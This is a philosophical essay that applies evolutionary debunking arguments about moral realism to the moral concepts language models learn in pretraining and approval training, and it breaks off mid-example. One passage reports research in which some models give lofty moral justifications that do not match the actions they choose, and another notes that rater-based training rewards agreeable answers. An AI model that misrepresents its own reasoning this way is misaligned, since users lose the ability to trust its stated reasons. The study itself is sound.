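# Evolutionary debunking arguments applied to moral concepts learned by AI training

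## Moral realism, debunking and how language models are trained

The premise of an evolutionary debunking argument is that natural selection shaped people's moral beliefs, favouring whatever helped people survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. The conclusion is that anyone who learns this loses their reason to trust those beliefs as reports of moral facts. Philosophers have debated such arguments for about twenty years, mostly in response to Sharon Street and Richard Joyce, who each published a version in 2006. A similar argument can be made about language models, with training in place of natural selection.

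Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to torment a dog for fun, and the model answers that it is, because cruelty is wrong. In one stage of training, developers trained the model to predict human writing, which often says that cruelty is wrong. In another stage, they trained it to give answers that human raters liked, and raters like this one. Nobody ever checked the answer against the moral facts, and it is hard to say what such a check would look like. Does this history give anyone a reason to doubt that the model's answer tracks a moral fact?

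A user who already thought that cruelty is wrong can go on thinking so, but may lose the right to count the model's agreement as further evidence. That loss matters more on questions where the user had no settled view and went to the model to get one. It matters even more for developers who hope that a very capable model will correct people's moral mistakes. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) noted that researchers had not discussed debunking arguments in work on AI alignment, the problem of getting capable AI systems to act on an appropriate set of values. They were mostly concerned with the human values that developers would aim at, whereas the cruelty case is about the moral concepts that a model has already learned.

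### Moral realism and its rivals

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are stance-independent, meaning they are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the idea with a diamond, which would be made of carbon even if everyone believed otherwise, but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that price. Realists think the wrongness of cruelty is like the diamond's composition, so if everyone came to approve of tormenting dogs, everyone would be mistaken. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned toward moral realism.

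Realists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Naturalists hold that they are natural facts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes as the kind that scientific methods tell us about. In the standard toy example, goodness is pleasure, so finding out whether something is good means finding out whether it is pleasant. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are a separate kind, neither natural nor supernatural. This difference matters for debunking because it is fairly easy to see how pain could affect what people write, and much harder to see how a non-natural fact could.

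Three rival views come up repeatedly:

- Constructivists accept that there are moral truths but deny that they are independent of us. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) has it, such truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions of choice.
- Error theorists think that moral claims aim at truth and always miss, because the world contains nothing that would make them true. An atheist thinks the same about the sentence "God loves you".
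- Expressivists explain the meaning of moral claims through the non-cognitive mental states that people express with them (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ethical Expressivism*), such as disapproval. A.J. Ayer's early relative of the view treated "Stealing money is wrong" as little more than "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone.

A debunking argument affects some of these views more than others. An error theorist already thinks our moral beliefs are false, so has no moral knowledge to defend. A constructivist can say that our attitudes help to settle what the moral truths are, so a process that shaped those attitudes did not lead us away from independent truths. Street herself took this position. A realist has to explain why our moral beliefs would match the moral facts. Realism alone does not explain this, because if the moral facts do not depend on our minds, all of us could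 be wrong about them.

### Losing the support for a belief

In *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, Sinclair quotes Joyce's best-known illustration, from Joyce's 2006 book. One pill makes people believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he lost. Someone who has long believed that he lost discovers that somebody once slipped them the "lost" pill. Napoleon did lose, and the discovery is no evidence that he didn't, but the person is no longer justified in being confident that he did. Joyce puts the belief "on the dubious list" until the person finds other evidence for it.

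The philosopher John Pollock introduced the terms "rebutting defeater" and "undercutting defeater", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. A defeater is information that takes away a reason for believing something. Suppose a wall looks red. If the person who painted it says it is white, you have a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the wall is not red. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on the wall, you have an undercutting defeater. The lamp is no evidence that the wall isn't red, because red walls also look red under red light, but it means that how the wall looks is no longer a good guide to its color.

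The pill is an undercutting defeater, and so is the evolutionary story if the argument works. *Debunking Moral Beliefs* states the right response to such a defeater explicitly: someone who accepts a debunking argument should suspend judgment, but isn't justified in denying what they used to believe. Even a completely successful argument about the chatbot would leave "cruelty is wrong" as likely to be true as everyone's other evidence makes it.

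Getting from "unsupported" to "probably false" takes another premise. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a metaethics lecture handout, illustrates this with a second example of Joyce's. John is paranoid about Sally and would conclude that she is out to get him no matter what she did, so his belief is not evidence about Sally. To conclude that he is probably wrong, we would need separate evidence that Sally is unlikely to be plotting against anyone. Joyce tries to supply the moral counterpart, an independent reason to think that there are no moral demands on us. The handout objects that this reason, if it is any good, establishes the sceptical conclusion by itself and makes the evolutionary argument unnecessary. That seems right, so the undercutting version is the one worth applying to language models.

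Unlike natural selection or a training run, the pill delivers a single belief. Particular moral judgments also depend on what a person or a model later encounters. Joyce's answer, which Sinclair also reports, is a "concept pill" that makes people form beliefs about Napoleon in general, while triggers in the environment unrelated to Napoleon determine which beliefs they form. Joyce thinks these beliefs are no better justified than the one the first pill produces. The concept pill is a closer match for a language model, which gets a concept of cruelty and some habits of applying it from training, and then judges whatever case the user describes.

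How much the pill should worry us also depends a good deal on its manufacturer. In Joyce's story, we naturally assume that nobody checked the history. Suppose instead that the manufacturer had read the histories carefully, and would have put "won" in the pill if Napoleon had won. The person's belief that Napoleon lost is then caused, indirectly, by the fact that he lost. Philosophers say that a process tracks the truth in some domain if it produces beliefs because they are true. Someone who learned that their pill came from the careful manufacturer would have much less reason to doubt the belief. Much of the dispute over trained models is about whether their training is more like the careful manufacturer or the one who never checked.

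Someone who doubts their belief about Napoleon can check it in a history book. But if they doubt all of their moral beliefs at once, they have no obvious way to check them, because any moral premise they might use came from the same source.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers and a fixed procedure for combining them. Developers set the numbers through three broad kinds of training. They mix and repeat these kinds, so the order here is a simplification.

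Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. Software feeds the model a stretch of writing from a book or a website, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have got a higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody defines cruelty for the model. But many sentences are easier to complete for a system that can predict which acts a narrator is about to condemn, so training favours internal machinery that makes those predictions. According to a news article from IBM Think, the systems learn "how people typically talk about ethical questions." A model that has only been pretrained will continue a sermon or a torturer's memoir with equal fluency.

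Approval training turns this general imitator into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In some versions, another AI system rates the answers using principles that the developers wrote. The model is therefore shaped by an estimate of what people approve of. Training reinforces anything that raters reliably like, whether they like it because it is true, because it is polite or because it agrees with them.

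Training on verifiable rewards replaces the raters with a check that does not depend on opinion. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a unit test, a small program, runs the model's code and compares the output with the right one. Ethics has no comparable check. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) lists the lack of rule-based verifiers for ethical justifications among the obstacles to training models in moral argument. To get around this, the paper had a model argue moral dilemmas and then judge its own arguments against one another on several dimensions of quality, and used the results of this tournament as the reward. The paper warns that such training "selects for how arguments sound". This is still approval training, but the model does the rating. Predicting people and pleasing raters therefore shape a model's moral concepts, while the one kind of training that relies on something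 other than opinion has little effect on them.

### Learned concepts and how researchers find them

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A learned concept is an internal representation that the model uses to sort cases. It is often a direction in the activations, meaning that texts about one sort of thing shift the numbers one way, and other texts shift them less or the opposite way.

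Researchers can look for a concept in a model with a probe, which is a very simple classifier. They collect sentences that people have labelled, for instance as describing wrong acts or innocent ones, run them through the model and record the activations. Then they train the probe to guess the labels from the activations alone, and test it on new sentences. If such a simple classifier guesses well, the distinction must already have been in the model in an easily readable form.

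A method similar to probing compares average activations instead of training a classifier. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used it on seven pretrained models and the seven assistants that developers had made from them. They used a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they ran about 200 short scenarios through a model, averaged the activations, and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios to get a direction. They then tested the directions on human-labelled Reddit posts that they had not used to construct them.

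In all seven pretrained models, all five directions separated moral content from mere breaches of convention, though the lowest reported score was only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. Later training changed these existing directions, and its effects differed between companies. It sharpened the care direction in one Llama model and blurred all five in one Qwen model. The models therefore had at least rough moral concepts before raters approved any of their outputs, so an argument about where those concepts came from has to address training on prediction as well as training on approval.

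A standing worry about probes is that they can pick up a distinction the model never uses. Yu and colleagues addressed this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model is running. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the model's answers to a morality questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to how much of the direction they added, which is decent evidence that the directions affect the models' behavior.

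People supplied the labels, so a probe's high score means that the model sorts cases much as the annotators do. The score is not evidence about moral facts, and a better probe would not help a realist who wants to know whether the annotators' sorting matches the stance-independent truth.

### What "belief" means for a model

Here, saying that a model believes cruelty is wrong means only that it has a stable disposition to assert the claim and act on it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) traces one such account of belief to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom believing something is, roughly, being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defends attributing undemanding states of this general kind to language models but urges much more caution about conscious experience. The debunking question doesn't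 depend on whether models are conscious, because a disposition can have a good or bad origin either way.

Another argument from training, easily confused with this one, is that a model has no beliefs or does no reasoning because it merely learned to predict text. Ignacio Cofone, a legal scholar at Oxford, told IBM Think that "what we are seeing is not moral reasoning" and said the models are instead predicting the next word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that predicting the next token is a description so general that it covers many different tasks. Finishing the sentence "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both next-token prediction and a logic exercise. The debunking argument requires the opposite assumption, that the model does have the belief, and is about whether that belief has any support.

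Even the thin notion of belief requires a model's actions to fit what it says, and they do not always do so. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the moral justifications that models wrote with the actions they chose, and found that some models gave high-minded justifications for choices that did not match them. The paper hypothesizes that alignment training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". If a model praises kindness and then picks the unkind option, it has only a habit of speech, and a debunking argument has no belief to undermine. A model's condemnation of cruelty is a better test case, provided that the model also declines to help with the cruelty.

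## Street's Darwinian dilemma, premise by premise

Much of the debate about debunking goes back to Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Street starts from the empirical premise that natural selection greatly influenced what people value. She then asks realists how that influence relates to the evaluative truths they believe in. Realists can say that the two are related or that they are not, and Street argues that either answer creates a problem for realism.

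Street's argument targets evaluative judgments in general, meaning all judgments about what is good or what someone has reason to do. These include non-moral judgments such as "I should step back from this cliff" as well as moral ones such as "cruelty is wrong". She presents the evolutionary story as a conditional. She is sceptical of its details but thinks the outline is secure enough to be worth pursuing.

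### The premise about natural selection

Some evaluative judgments would be disastrous for any creature that made them. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would run off cliffs and assail its own young, and its outlook would soon die out with it. Street therefore expects that selection put heavy pressure on what our ancestors valued. She thinks the values people hold today bear this out. Across cultures and periods, people tend to accept that:

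- if something would help them survive, that is a reason to do it
- they owe more to their own children than to strangers
- they have reason to treat well someone who has treated them well
- they have reason to shun or punish someone who has deliberately done harm.

Biologists can explain each of these. Genes for helping relatives can spread because relatives often carry the same genes (kin selection), and helping those who help back can benefit both sides (reciprocal altruism). Street argues that if people everywhere thought that kindness calls for harm in return, or that strangers' children come before their own, we would have strong evidence that selection had little influence on human values. But we don't find this pattern, and chimpanzees seem drawn to help those who groomed them or shared food with them.

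Nobody inherits the belief that one ought to help those who help you. Differences in who holds it are probably due to upbringing and culture, and selection can only act on heritable differences. Street answers this problem by distinguishing full judgments from what she calls basic evaluative tendencies. A basic tendency is an unreflective, nonlinguistic pull to experience one thing as calling for another, such as a bird's pull to feed its chicks. A full judgment requires language and the ability to step back and question it. Selection acted directly on the tendencies, which then influenced the judgments.

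Street accepts that people often reject what their basic tendencies suggest. She needs only the claim that if those tendencies had been very different, our considered judgments would have been very different too, in loosely corresponding ways. For example, male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon mate with them. If we had evolved to feel as lions do, our considered views about infanticide would presumably be different.

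### If selection and moral truth are unrelated

Suppose the realist says that selection had nothing to do with moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat, which might get there, but only by luck. A great many other sets of values are logically possible. Creatures could value plants above people, or think that an object's being purple was a reason to scream at it. If selection shaped our values without regard to the truth, it would be an astonishing coincidence for most of them to be true. Street concludes that, on this option, most of our evaluative judgments are probably mistaken.

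"Probably off track" is a stronger verdict than the one in Joyce's pill story, where the belief about Napoleon merely lost its support. It depends on treating every logically possible set of values as a serious candidate for the truth. Hopster (2018) reports in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* that some realists reject this assumption. They argue that many of Street's alternatives are unintelligible or conceptually confused, which would make a rough match between our values and the truth less surprising. Hopster answers that these realists need a reason from their own theory to expect the remaining candidates to resemble the values that evolution favored. They seem unlikely to find one after conceding that evolution and moral truth are unrelated. The weaker complaint, that the realist has no explanation for the match, doesn't depend on which sets of values are candidates.

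On this option, we can't rely on reflection to correct our values, because reflection tests some evaluative judgments against others, and all the ones we started with are suspect. Street agrees that thousands of years of reflection have changed our values a great deal, but she compares the process to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Science avoids this problem. Ancestors who misjudged where a fire was got burned, so our starting beliefs about our surroundings are not mostly wrong.

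### If selection tracked moral truth

The realist can say instead that selection favored true evaluative judgments because they were true, which Street calls the tracking account. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested a version of it to her in correspondence, in which evolution may have selected us for responding to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed. Our ancestors would then have done better by seeing what they really had reason to do.

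Street points out that the tracking account is a scientific hypothesis and has to compete with others. That alone is awkward for non-naturalists, who usually say that moral facts don't cause anything. To use it, they have to say that moral facts affected who survived.

Her rival hypothesis is the adaptive link account, on which evaluative judgments helped our ancestors by linking circumstances to useful responses. A reflex links touching a hot surface to withdrawing the hand, and a Venus flytrap links an insect's arrival to the closing of the trap. Similarly, the judgment that a favor deserves a favor links being helped to helping in return. In an endnote, Street distinguishes noticing who has helped you from pairing that circumstance with a response. The noticing has to be accurate, or you will waste favors on the wrong people. The pairing benefits you if helping back does, whether or not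 there is also a moral truth that favors should be returned.

Street thinks the adaptive link account is clearly the better explanation, partly because it is more parsimonious. Both accounts agree that ancestors who valued their children looked after them and so left more descendants. The tracking account adds that these ancestors were right to value their children, and that being right is what helped them. As it stands, the comparison on parsimony is her least persuasive. Realists already believe in moral truths for other reasons, so the tracking account doesn't add to what they think exists. But it does give those truths a causal role, which realists still have to explain.

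This leads to her complaint that it is unclear why grasping a moral truth would help an animal. Knowing about fires and predators obviously helps. But many truths are useless to most animals, such as truths about electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and a sense organ for detecting them would use energy for no benefit. A non-natural moral truth can't physically affect an animal the way a fire or a predator can. Naturalists are better placed, since natural facts do have effects, though Street argues that this only postpones the problem.

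Her last and most convincing comparison is about how well each account explains why people hold these values and not others. According to the tracking account, people think they have special duties to their children because they do have such duties. That restates the conviction without explaining it. The account does worse with tendencies that many people now reject. Humans have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and a realist who thinks this is wrong can't say that it evolved because it was right. The adaptive link account explains both cases, because favoring one's own group would have steered help toward relatives and toward people likely to repay it. It also explains why people lack certain values, such as a belief that they should scream at purple things, which would not have helped their ancestors.

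A realist might restrict the tracking account to the judgments that survive correction, such as the judgment that outsiders matter too. Street replies that people can correct one evaluative judgment in light of others even if none of those judgments tracks independent truths.

The realist could also reply that moral insight is a byproduct of something else that evolution favored. Humans can do astrophysics, for example, though nobody thinks selection favored our ancestors for that ability. Street answers that astrophysics refines a more basic ability to find out about the physical world, which selection did favor. The realist must then say whether the basic ability behind moral insight had any connection with moral truth. If it had none, a specialized capacity for detecting moral truths arose by accident, which Street finds about as likely as a fully developed eye arising that way. If it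 had one, the realist must return to the tracking account.

Street's own solution is to give up realism, since the match is no coincidence if evaluative truth depends on our attitudes.

### Joyce's version and Kahane's two premises

Joyce's argument is mainly about our capacity to make moral judgments, whereas Street's is about their content. Levy and Levy (2020) summarize Joyce's argument in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*. Cooperation benefits us in the long run, but cheating often brings an immediate gain. People who see cooperation as morally required find it easier to resist cheating, so selection favored a moral sense that worked as a "motivational bulwark". This explanation doesn't require that any act was ever wrong. Joyce concludes that we have no grounds for our moral beliefs one way or the other, and suggests that we keep using moral language as a useful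 fiction.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduced arguments of this kind to two premises and a conclusion:

- Causal premise: some process X explains why a person believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is off track, meaning that it does not track the truth about p.
- Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

The clearest example of an off-track process is deciding what to believe by flipping a coin. Most cases are less clear, because every belief has some causes that are unrelated to its truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no objection to relativity. So Kahane's causal premise requires the off-track process to explain the belief so fully that it leaves no room for processes that do track the truth.

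Kahane also points out that debunkers often assume, without saying so, that realism is the right account of moral claims. If there are no independent moral truths, evolution can't have made us miss them. The assumption matters in everyday moral argument, where utilitarians such as Peter Singer have used evolutionary explanations to discredit their opponents' intuitions. One such intuition is that it is worse to push someone in front of a trolley than to divert the trolley toward them. Opponents who aren't realists can ignore this argument, and those who are can reply that evolution also explains our concern for other people's pleasure and pain, which utilitarianism largely depends on.

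Street and Joyce reach different conclusions from similar premises. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, takes both to argue that if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified. This conditional implies only that nobody can consistently accept both realism and the claim that our moral beliefs are justified. Street thinks it is far-fetched that most of our values are mistaken, so she rejects realism. Joyce thinks moral claims purport to describe requirements that hold regardless of anyone's attitudes, so he accepts that moral beliefs are unjustified. Someone undecided about realism can accept the conditional without drawing either conclusion.

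Joyce's scepticism is also narrower, because it applies to morality but not to ordinary practical reasons. He needs some of those reasons to recommend the useful fiction. According to Kahane, if the realist reading is correct for all reasons for action and the debunking argument works, then nobody can justifiably believe that they have reason to do anything.

### How strong is the evidence for the causal premise?

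Debunkers have usually relied on a story about how evolution could have produced our moral faculties. Isserow (2019) calls this a "how-possibly" story in *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*. Levy and Levy asked whether there is evidence that evolution did produce them, and concluded that there is little.

The moral sense Joyce describes should appear in every culture, ideally at about the same age. Joyce cites the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who found that American children of about three could tell moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventions. But later studies found that Indians often treated rules about food and clothing as moral when Americans saw them as conventional, and in some studies the distinction appeared only in the late teens. Brain imaging hasn't found a region active in all moral judgments and in nothing else, but this is weaker evidence against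 his theory, which doesn't strictly require one.

Levy and Levy object to Street that attitudes to slavery, the status of women and gay rights have shifted within centuries or even decades, which is much too fast for natural selection. They also suspect that she picked convenient examples. Many people believe that racism is deplorable, or that we should look after the interests of future generations, and it is hard to see how such beliefs would help anyone reproduce. Believing that it is fine to kill one's stepchildren might well help, but very few people believe it. Street can answer that culture and reflection have pulled our judgments away from our basic tendencies, but this answer depends on how good the evidence is that we have those tendencies.

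The biological theories she mentions don't supply much of that evidence. Kin selection comes down to Hamilton's rule, on which selection favors an altruistic act when

rB − C > 0

where r is the genetic relatedness between the altruist and the recipient, B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the cost to the altruist. For a parent and child r is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. When it is less than that, the theory can predict conflict between parent and child. The rule is also about behavior. An ant can satisfy it without believing anything about what it owes its sisters.

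In *The evolution of moral belief*, Dale (2022) defends a weaker causal premise that fits the evidence better. He adopts the philosopher Chandra Sripada's Innate Biases Model, which holds that evolution gave us a general capacity to learn norms of any kind, and likes and aversions that make some norms more likely to catch on. These biases have less content than Street's tendencies. For example, I feel warmly toward someone who treats me well, but my culture supplies the thought that I ought to repay them.

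The best evidence for such biases concerns incest. On Israeli kibbutzim, adults raised unrelated children together in groups. Nobody told the children to avoid one another sexually, but once grown, they almost never married or slept with members of their own group. This suggests that people develop a sexual aversion to those they grow up with, who are normally their siblings. Almost every recorded society has a norm against incest, but some encourage first cousins to marry while others forbid marriage within a whole tribe. We would expect this if cultures built their different rules on a shared biological bias. Food taboos show a similar pattern. In a study of 78 cultures, meat, which is unusually likely to carry disease, was by far the food most likely to be taboo, but the forbidden meats differ from place to place.

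Even the incest case is contested, and Levy and Levy cite work that questions the mechanism behind it. An evolutionary explanation is harder still to establish for rules against harm, which matter more for a belief like "cruelty is wrong". Nearly every society restricts harm, but some permit harming outsiders, and others permit harming women or disabled people within the group. Dale suggests that we have an inborn bias against harming members of our own group, and that culture decides who belongs to it. That may be right, but culture would then settle most of what people disagree about. Levy and Levy think a very general rule against harming people indiscriminately needs no biological explanation, since any intelligent agents might come up with it, just as people everywhere cover their heads in the sun. Dale replies that harming others often benefits the person who does it in the short term,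 so we shouldn't expect people to work out the rule reliably.

Dale settles on the premise that natural selection explains most of our moral beliefs to a significant extent. He admits that this may weaken the debunking argument. Street's reply that our tools of reflection are contaminated assumes that they are contaminated throughout. If other influences were present from the start, reflection may have some sound judgments to work with. Kahane similarly argues that if we can tell roughly which beliefs evolution influenced most, we should lower our confidence in those beliefs in proportion to that influence, rather than give them all up.

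### Would a cultural origin be any better?

Even if culture supplied most of the content of our moral beliefs, this would help realists only if culture tracked moral truth better than natural selection does. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, doubts that it does. A norm can spread because it holds a group together or because powerful people like it, and neither reason has any obvious connection to whether the norm is true.

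Hopster argues that realists who deny that evolution explains our moral beliefs need another explanation. Several have proposed that people came to grasp the moral truths by reasoning. This is a claim about history, so historians' explanations can compete with it. Hopster sketches such an explanation for the growth of concern for people outside one's own community. It draws on evolved empathy, a norm of impartiality, lessons learned from history and long public argument, none of which requires an independent truth that everyone deserves respect. He adds that this concern took a very long time to spread and is still disputed, which he finds hard to reconcile with people having grasped a truth. That last point is weak, because people also took a very long time to discover germs. The rest is plausible, but Hopster says that the detailed historical work remains to be done.

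One objection to how this contest is set up comes from *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017), which argues that if people sometimes hold a moral belief because they recognized a good reason for it, an explanation that cites only biological, psychological and social causes is incomplete. An explanation of why mathematicians believe a theorem would be incomplete in the same way if it never mentioned the proof. This is a fair point against debunkers, who can't show that moral truths played no part in history just by describing history without mentioning them. But realists can't assume that the truths did play a part, either, whereas with a theorem we can point to the proof and check it.

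Moving from biology to culture creates a difficulty for the debunker too. Levy and Levy note that evolutionary debunking seemed to improve on older forms of scepticism because it claimed to have scientific evidence that we are probably wrong, not just that we might be. If the argument is instead about whatever caused our moral beliefs, debunkers have to provide such evidence again for each new cause.

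Street anticipated the move at the end of her paper, where she writes that the dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian" and could start from any causal influence that meets two conditions. First, the influence must be extensive enough that scepticism would follow if it were distorting. Second, there must be a better scientific explanation of its effects than that it tracked the truth. Culture probably meets the first condition, and Hopster's unfinished history bears on the second. A language model gets all of its moral concepts from training, so training meets the first condition more clearly than natural selection does for us, and the dispute is then about the second.

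## What makes a belief's origin undermine it

Kahane's epistemic premise says that a process is off track if it doesn't track the truth, but philosophers disagree about what that amounts to. *Debunking Debunked?*, a philosophy thesis, finds several different epistemic principles behind the arguments of Joyce, Street and an earlier debunker, Gilbert Harman. Four readings matter most here. Perhaps a bad origin means that:

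- you would hold the belief even if it were false
- you could easily have got the question wrong
- you are unlikely to be reliable, given where the belief came from
- the facts don't explain why you believe what you do.

The choice of test matters for language models because a model's belief could pass one test and fail another. Suppose every model that learns from human writing ends up condemning cruelty. Then no such model could easily have believed otherwise, but it doesn't follow that their agreement is evidence that cruelty is wrong.

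### Believing it even if it were false

A belief is sensitive if you would not have held it had it been false. If a broken thermometer always reads 20 degrees, your belief that it is 20 degrees is insensitive when based on that reading, even if the temperature happens to be 20. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, add that the test must hold fixed the method you used to form the belief. In an example they take from Robert Nozick, a grandmother sees that her grandson looks well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would still have believed he was well. But she would have been relying on their word instead of her eyes, so this does not undermine the belief she formed by looking at him.

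Joyce once argued along these lines. He imagined a world with moral requirements that bind everyone and a world with none, and pointed out that natural selection would produce the same moral judgments in both. But a similar comparison would also undermine perceptual beliefs, since we would still think we had hands if there were no physical objects and we only seemed to see them. Whether a belief is sensitive depends on what you would think in a less remote situation, the one most similar to the actual situation in which that particular belief is false. Suppose you see a boy tormenting a dog and think he is acting wrongly. If he had not been acting wrongly, he would probably have been brushing the dog instead, and you would have noticed. So your belief is sensitive, provided that tormenting dogs really is wrong.

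The test breaks down when applied to the general principle. Philosophers usually hold that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been false, because two possible acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. On the standard account of "if A had been so, B would have been so", any such statement is automatically true when A is impossible. Every belief in a necessary truth therefore counts as sensitive, even when someone came to believe a theorem by flipping a coin.

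A debunker can insist that the question still makes sense, and that we would have condemned cruelty even if it had somehow been fine. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that we would also have kept our beliefs if different principles had connected brain states to conscious experiences, so this version of the test would undermine much more than ethics. Korman and Locke (2023) write in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking* that virtually all contemporary epistemologists consider sensitivity unimportant.

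This reading would also make the history of a belief less relevant than debunkers suppose. Baras (2020), in *No need to get up from the armchair*, argues that debunking arguments from insensitivity don't depend on empirical research, though they seem to at first glance. If moral facts have no effects, nobody's moral beliefs respond to them, however evolution or training shaped those beliefs.

### Easily getting it wrong

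A belief is safe if you could not easily have reached a false belief on the same question, or a similar one, by the same method. A pill that unpredictably makes people believe either that Napoleon won or that he lost produces unsafe beliefs. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine someone whose rules for calculating tips are bad but happen to give the right answer, $2.00, for 20% of $9.98. That person would get this tip right every time, but the belief is still unsafe because the same rules would have given a wrong answer for another bill.

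Safety works better than sensitivity for necessary truths, because your belief could have been different even if the truth could not. But it creates a problem for evolutionary debunkers, who often say that selection was bound to make us value our children. If we do have reason to value them, we could not easily have been wrong about it. Stronger selection pressure therefore makes the belief safer, as long as it is true.

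Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, compares the evolution of morality to a roulette wheel, where a slightly different push gives a different result. Chimpanzees and bonobos share 99.6% of their genes, but chimpanzees are violent and male-dominated, while coalitions of females lead the more peaceful bonobos. The primatologist Richard Wrangham attributes this difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but were absent to the south, where bonobos live. If the location of a few thousand gorillas made such a difference, small changes in our ancestors' surroundings might have given us very different moral beliefs.

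Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that a history like this would be a reason to doubt that our moral beliefs are safe. But Wrangham's explanation is weak evidence for such a history, because it concerns how two ape species behave, not what anyone believes. It is also unclear whether evolution could "easily" have taken a different course. Developers can at least repeat a language model's training with changes and see whether the belief survives.

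Learning that a belief is unsafe doesn't always undermine it. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine a mad scientist who rolls a die and will turn you into a brain in a vat unless it lands on six. It lands on six, and you later learn what happened. You could very easily have been wrong about having hands, but you have no reason to doubt that you have them.

### Modal security

Clarke-Doane and Baras nevertheless defend the principle that if evidence undermines a belief without being evidence that it is false, it must give us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. They call this principle modal security, since both properties concern what would or could have happened. The evolutionary story seems to give us no such reason. It gives no reason to think that basic moral truths could have been different, and it doesn't by itself imply that our beliefs could easily have been different. If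 the principle is right, someone can learn that evolution explains our moral beliefs without reference to their truth, and remain as justified in those beliefs as before.

The obvious objection to the principle is that a belief's origin can undermine it even if the belief could not have been false. For example, Jan uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime, then learns that it was stuck for its last ten answers, all of which were "prime". All ten numbers are in fact prime, and necessarily so. The stuck computer could not easily have answered differently, yet Jan should clearly stop relying on those answers. Clarke-Doane and Baras agree that he should, but say that his beliefs were unsafe after all, because he could easily have typed in a number that isn't prime.

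To block that reply, Clarke-Doane and Baras consider Aya, whose computer gives the same correct answers in every possible world. She then gets evidence that it generates them at random. They doubt that this case is coherent, since a machine that could not have answered differently is hardly random. They also suggest that Aya's method was "trusting a random number generator", which is generally unsafe. This second reply raises a problem, because a debunker can describe our own method as trusting whatever attitudes helped our ancestors reproduce, and call that unsafe too. Clarke-Doane and Baras acknowledge that nobody has a settled way to decide which description is right, but they point out that realists can equally choose a description on which our moral beliefs are safe.

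Korman and Locke argue that every version of the principle is either too weak to stop the debunker or too strong to be true. On a weak version, evidence undermines a belief only if it leaves you unjustified in believing that the belief is safe. Suppose you think your belief that promises create obligations is safe, partly because promises do create obligations and would do so in any similar situation. If the evolutionary story undermines that moral belief, it also undermines your grounds for thinking it safe. As they put it, "defeat trickles up", so the debunker satisfies the requirement.

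A strong version of the principle says that undermining evidence must give you a positive reason to think your belief is not secure, meaning unsafe or insensitive. Korman and Locke object with a case adapted from Clarke-Doane and Baras. Wanda believes Abe's claim that worms are insects because Ben has vouched for Abe. Cas, whom she has good reason to trust, then tells her that Ben is unreliable. Wanda has learned nothing that counts against Abe, but she should no longer take his word about worms. Clarke-Doane and Baras had already revised their principle to allow for such cases, and Korman and Locke argue that the revised principle no longer blocks debunking arguments.

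This seems to me a good reply to anyone who hopes to dismiss debunking with modal security alone. But it doesn't show that the evolutionary story undermines moral beliefs, since defeat can trickle up only if there is some defeat to begin with.

*Debunking Epistemic Achievement and Undermining Defeat* (2022) rejects the principle for a different reason. If knowledge is an achievement, meaning that it requires getting something right through one's own abilities, then new information can undermine a belief without casting doubt on its safety or sensitivity.

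### Rosie and the envelope

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the same difficulty with Rosie, a robot whose goal is to make her world as good as possible, as measured by a formula in a sealed envelope. She wakes up in a simulation, and its creator, Ed, tells her that the envelope is on a desk outside the simulation. Nobody has opened it or knows what determined its contents. Ed chose Rosie's intuitions about goodness by asking Angela Merkel what reminded her of apple pie. Merkel answered helium, so Rosie feels drawn to making as much simulated helium as she can. In a hundred years, Ed will open the envelope and tell her how well she did.

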